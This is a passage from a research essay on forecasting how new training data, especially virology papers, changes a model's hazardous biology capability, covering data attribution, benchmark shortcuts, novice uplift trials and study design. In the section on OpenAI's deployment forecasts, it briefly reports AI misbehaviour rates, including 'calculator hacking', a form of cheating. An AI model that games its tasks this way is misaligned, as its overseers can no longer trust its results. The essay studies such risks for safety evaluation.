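These language-model tests all used fine-tuning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) instead tested MAGIC on models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that were learning a skill from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four families: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The models trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

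Attribution over the full run failed. As the calculation moved backwards through the smaller model's 30,518 steps, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores ended up too large for the computer to represent. When Lee and colleagues reran the calculation with a cap on the gradient's size, the scores were finite, but their LDS was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, neither distinguishable from chance.

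Short windows worked much better. The researchers took checkpoints of the larger model at four stages, trained each for 100 more steps on new data, and traced only those steps:

| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved, of 200 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill appeared | 0 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 |

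Accuracy fell quickly as windows got longer. In one series with the smaller model, LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, explain that methods of this type treat a curve as a straight line at each step. This adds a small error each time, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. A higher learning rate makes each error larger. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest, which was 12 times the lowest.

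If the invented developer trains on 4 million tokens per step, its 200-billion-token run will take 50,000 steps. A window of 100 steps covers 0.2% of the run.

### Single documents and families of data

The accurate scores also applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of text in runs that differed in batch size, optimiser or another training setting. The resulting rankings had correlations of between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from runs with different random seeds agreed no better. A paper that seems important in the developer's trial branch could therefore be unimportant in the full run, even with the same data and settings.

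Patterns across whole families did carry over. Worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among the blocks with the strongest effects. When the skill first appeared, their share of those blocks was 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the corpus.

However, they were over-represented among the most harmful blocks as well as the most helpful ones, so each family's average score was close to zero. A forecaster who added up the scores might have concluded that worked examples hardly mattered. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing one family at a time and training for eight passes over the remaining data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Without the isolated facts, it solved 126. Removing either of the other two families made little difference.

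For a safety forecast, the spread of the scores was a better warning sign than their sum. This finding is based on four families and one kind of arithmetic. The test problems also used the same format as the worked examples, so some of the effect may come from learning the format.

### Finding unsafe documents

Researchers often propose attribution as a way to find unsafe training data. Classifiers are an alternative that needs far less compute. Jiao and colleagues compared the two in their DATE-LM benchmark. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and used each method to rank all of them. In a harder version, the harmless data included safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests.

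The score in this table averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score less than 0.01. The attribution results are for Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters.

| Method | Harmless conversations | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LESS (gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data) | 0.70 | 0.52 |
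| Gradient similarity, adjusted for gradient length | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Some classifiers also did badly, including OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored 0.27 and 0.25. But the look-alikes hardly affected any of the classifiers, while they badly misled the attribution methods, which ranked many refusals as unsafe because the refusals resembled the unsafe examples in style. A biosafety manual might cause the same error in the invented corpus, since it shares much of its vocabulary with a hazardous protocol.

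Attribution still found documents that mattered. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe and retrained, the model became safer. Attribution also beat keyword search at tracing facts to their sources after the team swapped names in the source texts to make word matching less useful. For a model with 8 billion parameters, gradient similarity put 63% of the supporting texts in its top 50, compared with 31% for keyword search. A simpler method, which compared the model's internal activity on the fact and the candidate source, also reached 63%, so the gradients added almost nothing.

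Kowal and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on surface resemblance by tracing a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "evil", rather than tracing one answer. This worked better than ordinary influence functions at finding the fine-tuning data that made models misbehave. A shortcut of measuring only how strongly each document activates the concept took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,161, and was often about as good as influence functions. However, they tested character traits rather than capabilities, and a model that knows no virology may have no internal direction for it.

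### The toxicity case

The best worked example of using attribution to change pretraining data concerns toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score every document by its influence on toxic completions, deleted the top-ranked documents, and retrained the model from scratch.

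Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of it reduced toxicity by only 33% and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Filtering with a plain toxicity classifier did better, lowering the average toxicity of the model's worst completions by 39%, although the comparison favours the classifier because it also scored the results.

Coalson and colleagues found that the top-ranked documents contained many common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that had nothing to do with toxicity. When Pan and colleagues traced long unsafe answers, the harmless tokens similarly outweighed the few unsafe ones. A document's total score also doesn't show which part is toxic, so deleting the whole document discards useful text too.

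The team then revised its method by subtracting each token's influence on non-toxic completions, which cancelled the effect of common words. They also selected tokens only from documents with many tokens in the top 1% of scores, taking those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus. They left the selected tokens in the data but penalised the model for predicting them. Across four models of up to a billion parameters, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 7 to 10.

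That is a large improvement over deleting documents, but its cause is unclear because the scoring, the unit of selection and the treatment all changed together. The penalty trains a model to avoid certain words, which leaving them out of the data would not do. A developer therefore can't use the result to estimate how much toxicity the same tokens would add to another model. The result does show that a ranking of whole documents can be nearly useless as a guide to action, even when penalising tokens within those documents can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

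Matlin and colleagues discuss this case and also note that nobody tested whether the pattern behind the token selections would identify toxic text in a new corpus, which a forecaster would need it to do. Selections made with the smallest model also worked for larger ones, but always on the same slice of web text.

### What built the ability, and what would raise it

Matlin and colleagues distinguish identifying the past data that contributed to an ability from predicting which new data would improve it, because how much a document helps depends on what the model has already learned.

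In the arithmetic study, the effect of the new data depended heavily on what the model had been trained on before. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on web text and another on code, neither of which included arithmetic, then trained both on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. The model pretrained on web text solved 26 of the 200 test problems, while the one pretrained on code solved 130. No score attached to the arithmetic data alone could predict both results. Tracing behaviour back only to the arithmetic data would also have missed the code's contribution, because the model had learned from the code in the earlier phase.

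Even with a fixed starting point, adding a group of documents differs from removing it, and Heo and colleagues capture part of the difference by keeping one more term in the approximation. Let u be the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) over the documents in the group, and let H_f be the curvature of the test loss f. Then

change in f from removal ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u

change in f from addition ≈ −(1/N) ∇fᵀu + (1/2N²) uᵀH_f u

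The first term changes sign when data is added instead of removed, but the second does not. Suppose that for one virology paper the first term is 0.010 and the second is 0.0004. For ten near-copies, the first term is ten times as large (0.10) and the second is a hundred times as large (0.04). Removing the ten copies would raise the loss by 0.14, but adding ten would lower it by only 0.06. Ordinary influence scores have no second term, so they give 0.10 in both cases and count the repeated information once for every copy.

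This overlap affects practical choices. When Heo and colleagues selected instruction data for a model with 8 billion parameters, picking the examples with the best individual scores worked worse than picking at random. Their corrected method beat the earlier ones on five of seven tests, but it is also reliable only for small changes. With the numbers above, the formula predicts that 25 copies would have no effect and that 30 would make the model worse, which is absurd for a paper that contains useful facts. An addition of 20 billion tokens is far too large for such a formula to be trusted.

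Matlin and colleagues therefore recommend using attribution to suggest a property of the data, such as "papers that restate results in plain language", and then testing that property on new data. Until then, the property is only a hypothesis, even if it makes sense to a person, because the attribution scores might instead reflect the papers' source or word choice.

### Tracing an ability the model doesn't have

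Matlin and colleagues also warn that near-chance accuracy limits attribution. If a model is guessing, almost no single document changes its accuracy, so there is no difference to trace. This is a particular problem for safety, because a developer can only claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability while the model does badly on tests of that capability.

Tracing loss instead of accuracy partly solves this. In the arithmetic study, the scores predicted changes in the larger model's loss with an LDS of 0.99 at a stage when that model solved none of the test problems. The smaller model's LDS at the equivalent stage was 0.61, and the predictions failed for two of the eight problems the researchers traced. Both models had already trained on a lot of arithmetic by then, whereas a model whose developer has filtered out virology would have seen much less of that subject.

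The windows also ended before most of the improvement in accuracy. The number of problems solved changed by only a few during each window, so the scores explained a fall in loss but didn't predict when the skill would appear. If the ability has a threshold, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies, loss may give no warning.

Quirke and colleagues have come closest to tracing how a model that lacked hazardous knowledge acquired it from new training data. They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the biology papers that WMDP's creators had collected. They used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on the model's loss on the hard-to-guess WMDP biology questions. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

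The scores clearly identified tokens that mattered for a test of hazardous knowledge. But Quirke and colleagues calculated them after training on the papers, and checked them by repeating that fine-tuning. They reported loss, so we can't estimate how much removing the tokens changed the number of WMDP questions the model answered correctly.

### Using attribution on the planned biology

The developer could still use attribution to decide what to test before making any forecast. It would first choose a target, such as the loss on the full text of correct answers to half of the virology questions. Tracing only the answer's letter would probably favour documents with a multiple-choice format. Following Coalson and colleagues, the developer could subtract each document's influence on ordinary biology questions, so that general scientific writing doesn't dominate the ranking.

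Scoring the corpus would take more compute than classifying it. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on one GPU to score a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. At the faster rate, the 20 billion tokens of biology would take 150 GPU-hours, compared with about 10 for a small fine-tuned classifier. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that training data influences small and large models in similar ways, which supports using a small model. But the threshold experiments are a reason for caution, since a model too small to learn rare virology facts may give misleading scores to the papers that contain them.

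A better option might be to run MAGIC on a short trial branch from the developer's own checkpoint. At 4 million tokens per step, a 100-step branch would use 400 million tokens. Tracing the average loss over all the chosen questions counts as one calculation, so the analysis would take as much compute as training on 1.2 to 2 billion tokens, at most 1% of the planned run. The developer would need to check the scores by repeating the branch with small, random parts of the data removed. If the scores passed, the developer would group them by type of text, such as virology papers, protocols and cell-biology lessons, and look for types with unusually strong effects in either direction.

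Suppose the cell-biology lessons stand out, although the hazard classifier flagged almost none of them. The developer would then train longer branches with and without the lessons, and test them on the other half of the virology questions. It would also need a branch with an equal amount of biology removed at random. The data that replaces the lessons can also affect the result. When Lee and colleagues removed web text from their mixture, the model solved 15 more problems than it did with random removal, but the share of arithmetic had also risen from 50% to 57%, so they could not tell which change caused the improvement.

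The developer would base its forecast on these branches, though extrapolating from them to 200 billion tokens would be uncertain. Attribution would have been worth the compute only if it led the developer to test a type of text it would otherwise have ignored. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing attribution with simpler ways of selecting data, giving each method the same total compute and counting the compute used to calculate the scores. In the invented case, a fair comparison would use the same number of GPU-hours for a classifier and a few extra trial branches, each leaving out a different subject.

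## Would a correct forecast of a test score be a forecast of danger?

All four methods predict a test score, or a loss that stands in for one, but the developer wants to know whether the model would help someone do serious harm. For the score to indicate this, it has to reflect knowledge, the model has to be able to apply that knowledge to practical work, and people have to achieve more with the model than without it. If any of these conditions fails, a correct forecast of the score can still mislead the developer.

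### Scoring 46% without any biology

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. That score beats both of their main filtered models and comes within seven points of the unfiltered one.

A model could pick up this habit from training data that contains no virology. If the hypothetical developer's test has the same flaw, a model that starts at 40% and learns only to prefer long answers could score 46% after training. The developer predicted that score for the biology data, so the forecast would look correct even though the model had learned no virology.

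O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts with the hard-to-guess and hidden-option versions of the test. To make the hard-to-guess version, they dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had all picked the right answer from the options alone. If those models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions.

The hidden-option version adjusts each answer's probability for length, because each extra word lowers it. This version excludes questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options, which leaves 1,076 questions.

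The filtered models scored 7 to 11 points lower when the options were hidden than on the hard-to-guess questions. The hard-to-guess questions may therefore still allow shortcuts, since a model can compare the options and discard the odd ones. But some of the difference may reflect partial knowledge, because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it.

### False biology that raised the score

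O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce their filtered models' knowledge by training them on false information. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the 24,453 threat-related papers in two ways. One set of rewrites introduced errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the papers radically and added many references to school-level cell biology.

Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that the text made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. The team had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors didn't form a consistent false account that a model could learn. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, especially in the subtler set.

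A forecaster could easily have predicted the rise in the score. A hazard classifier would probably have flagged many of the false papers, because they share vocabulary with the real ones, and a short trial branch might have shown the score going up. But the higher score probably did not mean that the model had gained hazardous knowledge.

The invented developer could use this result to design a control. It would train one trial branch on the real biology and another on a version with deliberately altered facts. If both branches gained six points on the virology test, most of the gain would probably come from familiarity with the subject's language or the test's format. If only the first branch gained, the developer would have better evidence that the model was learning virology.

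### What later training, tools and search add

A low score can be misleading too, because most forecasts are about a base model that answers from memory, while the released model has gone through post-training and may be able to run software or search the web. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, solved far more of Moonshot's hacking tasks than Kimi K3, the model it started from, so a test before the later training would have badly underestimated it.

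Tools can raise a model's score without any change to its parameters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. The changes raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The score of Moonshot's model fell by about as much when the company removed its security data, although the two tests are different.

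GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes models that can increasingly do some biological design work themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain to a person how to use the design software. A multiple-choice test of a base model doesn't measure the ability to do this work.

Search is a particular problem for filtered models because it can supply the facts that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract at hand. In the "open-book" version of the test, which included the abstract with each question, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, because filtering had not removed their ability to read.

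Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, made models much worse at the open-book questions. But no model resisted fine-tuning on the papers combined with access to the abstracts.

A developer can't conclude from this that search makes a filtered model dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can give the model a search tool can also use that tool directly, so the model may add little. The experiment also supplied the right abstract every time, whereas a real user would have to find it. To measure what a model adds, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't.

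### Novices in the laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This suits an inability claim, which is about what a model can do without safeguards.

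The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it.

The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Biology experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

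With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. At 21 of the 22 stages of work the team tracked, more people reached the stage in the group with models than in the other group. The evidence therefore favours a modest benefit but is also compatible with no benefit.

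### The same models on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people from non-scientific fields answered the question-based tests, alternating between having models and not having them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer design and coding tasks, each in only one of the two conditions.

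Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a smaller factor, about 3.5, from roughly 5% to just over 17%.

Both trials included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. By itself, o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. The table shows how much these and similar models helped novices. The first three rows give average scores, and the last two give the share of people who succeeded.

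| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (questions) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (questions) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology (design task on a computer) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The models helped a lot with questions and much less, if at all, with laboratory work. The comparison is rough because the two trials recruited different people, and the first two rows come from only ten people. But it fits Hong and colleagues' conclusion that tests of knowledge may overestimate how useful a model is in the laboratory.

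In the design task, Zhang and colleagues gave all the participants the main scientific paper they needed, and those without models did about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. The result is less certain than the others because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. Still, it suggests that a model's stored knowledge adds less when people already have the right document.

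Models can also help non-experts a lot with written work. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with those using only the internet. The Institute also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used models and whether they managed to grow cells. Since people chose how much to use the models, neither result shows whether using them more would make success more likely.

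### Why good answers didn't produce a virus

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts usually write test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may ask a vague question and fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Novices may also need to learn physical techniques that are easier to show than to describe. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Those with access to the models may also have used them badly, since 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

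*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) later examined conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task and found that the models' own mistakes mattered more than the original results suggested. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their final attempt.

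Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the hands-on work was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Some of those who made the wrong choice might also have failed at the physical work, so it is unknown how many would have succeeded with better advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did.

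About 48% of the 60 people made a workable choice, and 41% of those succeeded at the rest, so roughly 20% completed the task. If better advice raised the first figure to 95% and the second stayed the same, roughly 39% would complete it, almost double the original rate. A model that instead learned more facts about a stage where people rarely failed would hardly help, even if its test score rose by just as much. The invented developer's six extra points could therefore mean almost no uplift or a great deal, depending on which additional questions the model answers correctly.

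### Measuring uplift routinely

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argues that developers should make uplift studies a standard part of safety testing. It proposes reporting the ratio

U = performance with the model / performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people succeeded five times as often with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new capability possible. In a small trial, an infinite ratio can occur by chance. Even if 2% of people could do the task unaided, a group of 76 people working without the model would have about a one-in-five chance of no successes.

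They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues did all three for most of their tests, and found no fixed relationship between a model's score and what a person achieved with it. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the best model scored 21.1% alone, and novices using models scored 27.8%.

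Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to be 95% likely to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, which might be a fivefold improvement. They would require a safety claim to have statistical evidence that the true effect is below that limit, not just a failure to find a significant difference. The laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task makes a fivefold benefit unlikely but leaves a doubling possible.

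Because trials are slow, they suggest using existing ones to predict the uplift from new models:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Developers would then run new trials only as occasional checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a limit. If the formula worked, a developer could predict how new data would change each score, and then use those changes to predict the change in uplift. But someone would first have to fit the β values, which takes many comparable trials, and Vaccaro and colleagues' review of earlier studies found small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods.

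Even with perfect β values, the effect of one data addition would be hard to confirm. If each point on the virology test adds 0.02 to U for growing cells, the six extra points would add 0.12, which might raise the success rate from 55% to about 62%. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, more than ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

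A trial of novices also tests only some of the ways a model could contribute to harm. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so the results can't show whether a novice could manage the whole process. They also can't show how much a model would help a team of trained scientists, who need less help with basic techniques and are better at spotting mistakes.

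### Choosing a more realistic test

The developer could instead try to forecast the score on a test that is closer to laboratory work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, introduced one with 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI was concerned that tests built around images chosen for scientific papers might leave out the ambiguity of everyday results.

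A realistic test is a better guide to practical ability, but its scores are probably harder to forecast. A small proxy model, or a base model that can't yet use tools, might fail every task with or without the new biology data, so its scores couldn't be used to predict how the data would affect the larger model. WMDP is less realistic, but even a base model can answer some of its questions.

### What a low score is still good for

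Forecasting needs tests that are fast and repeatable, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that question tests are both. In a post on lessons from the laboratory trial, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. Creating a good question test can cost as much, with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. But researchers can run a finished test on any number of models, while they could not run an eight-week trial on each of the 1,050 models in DataDecide. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory.

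Proxy questions are also safer to publish than the dangerous tasks they stand in for, so outside researchers can check a developer's results. But the answers spread, and some participants in the trial run by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public tests online. The invented developer should therefore search its 20 billion tokens for its test questions before making a forecast, since a model that memorised the answers would score higher without becoming more capable.

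The main argument for proxy tests, which comes from WMDP, is that a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. METR notes that until recently, companies could use scores below expert level to help rule out risks. Leading models now beat experts on most of these biology tests, so the argument applies mainly to small and filtered models.

How well filtering works depends partly on search. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with ordinary internet access scored only 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so access to search doesn't guarantee that a person will find the answer. A filtered model that is good at interpreting sources might help them find it, even if it was trained on little virology. A trial could test this by comparing novices who have a filtered model with a search tool to novices who have an unfiltered model or search alone. If the filtered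 model gave almost no uplift over search alone, its low score without search would be much stronger evidence that filtering had reduced the danger. Until such a trial is run, the developer should at least run an open-book test as well.

If the developer forecasts that the virology score will pass 50%, it will probably lose one argument for the model's safety, but it can't conclude from this that the model will be dangerous. The practical benefit of the forecast is time, since a laboratory trial takes months and METR reports that safeguards can also take months to build. With a warning before training, the developer could start on both during training, or leave out the data.

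## How would anyone know that such a forecast works?

The most direct test is to write down the forecast, train the model with and without the new data, and compare the scores. No developer appears to have published such a test using a hazardous-capability evaluation. A single search of research papers posted since 2025 found none, but it did not cover news reports or company websites. Developers may also have run such tests privately.

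### The closest published check

OpenAI has tested a different kind of forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how common that fault would be after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

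They had also registered in advance a test of whether the forecasts would beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Overall, they did not. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was no better. They did best where rates had changed most. Rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the forecast was closer than "no change" in eight of those. The worst error was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7).

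Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, which makes the method look much stronger than the "no change" comparison does. But some faults are always far more common than others, so a forecaster who assumed no change would probably also have got a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues worked with a finished model, so their results don't show whether anyone can predict the effect of data before training. Wang and colleagues do forecast the effects of fine-tuning from the training data, but their forecasts cover preferences and unsafe answers, not hazardous knowledge.

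### The missing test

A very small experiment is a good template for a proper test. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained two-layer models on an artificial language and predicted when each would learn to copy patterns from earlier in a text. The warning sign was that part of the model began to attend to the previous token. Howe worked out a rule from one set of runs, put it on public record, and applied it unchanged to 20 new runs. Ten used a wider model and less repetitive text, and ten used a different language. The ability appeared within the predicted window in all 10 runs of the first group and 9 of the second.

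Howe also trained 15 models that could never learn the ability, for example because their text contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms on these. Howe then designed a language in which the warning sign would appear for an unrelated reason, and there the rule gave a false alarm on all ten models that couldn't learn the ability. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the sign and the ability, so the predicted window was wrong. Because Howe reported these failures, readers can tell where the rule works.

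A study of data additions could follow the same plan. Before any training, the forecasters would give an outside organisation the expected score change, a range, and the probability of a material rise for every addition and every evaluation. They would also fix the question format, the checkpoint to test, and how large a rise counts as material, perhaps three points. Otherwise they could choose the version of WMDP that suited their forecast after seeing the results.

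The method should be tested on additions that nobody used to build it. A method developed on biology papers could be tested on chemistry texts, security reports and ordinary mathematics. Some additions should be text that nobody expects to affect a hazardous score. Others could be traps like Howe's, such as chemical safety data sheets, which set off hazard classifiers but probably teach a model little that WMDP tests.

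The forecasts should cover the full list of evaluations, including those whose results are expected to stay the same. A forecaster who picks the evaluations afterwards can leave out the failures. People are also most likely to miss an unexpected change on a test that nobody thought relevant. Williams and colleagues also look for new kinds of misbehaviour after release, in case their list was incomplete.

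Each addition to the training data needs several runs with different random seeds. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* attributes 49% of the variation in one safety score to the training data and 32% to differences between pretraining runs on the same data (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026).

The method also has to beat simpler forecasts. The obvious baseline is to predict no change, and a few biologists and engineers could supply another by guessing from a description of the data. Experts may be easy to beat, since those who predicted the results of the novice laboratory trial greatly overestimated the participants' success. A count of flagged tokens would be harder to beat, at least on tests of specialist facts.

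### Why average error is the wrong measure

Suppose a study includes 100 additions to the training data, of which 90 leave the virology score unchanged and 10 raise it by ten points. A forecaster who always predicts no change has an average error of one point and misses all ten rises. A forecaster whose estimates are always two points too high has twice the average error but misses none of the rises.

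Real forecasts can show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues predicted how often a 14-billion-parameter model would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning on four datasets. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Fine-tuning data | Predicted rate | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions without safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
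| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The predictions were off by 4.0 points on average, and a forecast of no change would have been off by 4.2, so by that measure the method was hardly worth using. But it correctly predicted a rise every time, while a forecast of no change would have missed three rises of more than four points. Even this comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the team chose whichever strength for the added signal fit best.

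The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. After a false alarm, the developer may run unnecessary tests or leave out useful data. After a miss, it may publish weights that it can't take back. But a forecaster who predicts a rise every time will never miss one, so a study has to report false alarms as well.

### Zero misses in 30 trials

Even a perfect record can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a method correctly warns about all 30 additions that raised a hazardous score. If its true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − m)³⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

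m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A method that misses nearly one harmful addition in ten still has a 5% chance of catching all 30 in a study of 30. A perfect record in that study therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 10%. With one miss, the upper limit would be about 15%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 59 trials without a miss, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

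Only additions that actually raise a score count towards these totals. If 22% of additions did, the same as the share of yes answers in *Alignment Forecasting*, researchers would need about 136 additions to find 30. Thirty batches of papers from the same few journals wouldn't be enough, because a method that works on one batch will probably work on the others.

### Seven runs to see three points

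Researchers also have to establish whether each addition raised the score. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated runs and δ the change they want to detect. The number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with the addition and again without it, is about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 gives a 5% chance of finding a change where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With σ = 2, as for the noisiest DataDecide corpora, and δ = 3, the formula gives 6.97, or about seven runs per arm. If researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs, they need eight or nine per arm.

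| Runs per arm | Smallest change with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 points |
| 3 | 4.6 points |
| 7 | 3.0 points |
| 16 | 2.0 points |
| 28 | 1.5 points |

Too few runs make a forecasting method look safer than it is. Suppose a method predicts no change, but the score actually rises by three points. If the study fails to detect the rise, the researchers will record the wrong forecast as correct. Even with seven runs per arm, a study would miss about one in five three-point rises.

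A study of 30 additions, with seven runs for each and seven shared comparison runs without any addition, would take 217 runs. If each were a late-stage run of 50 billion tokens on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, the study would use about 300,000 GPU-hours, as much as training 20 of those models from scratch. Sharing the comparison runs saves a lot of compute, but if those seven happened to score low, all 30 additions would look more harmful than they are. A large AI company could probably afford the study, but few university groups could. The study would not show whether the method works on much larger models.

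### A warning from tests for scheming

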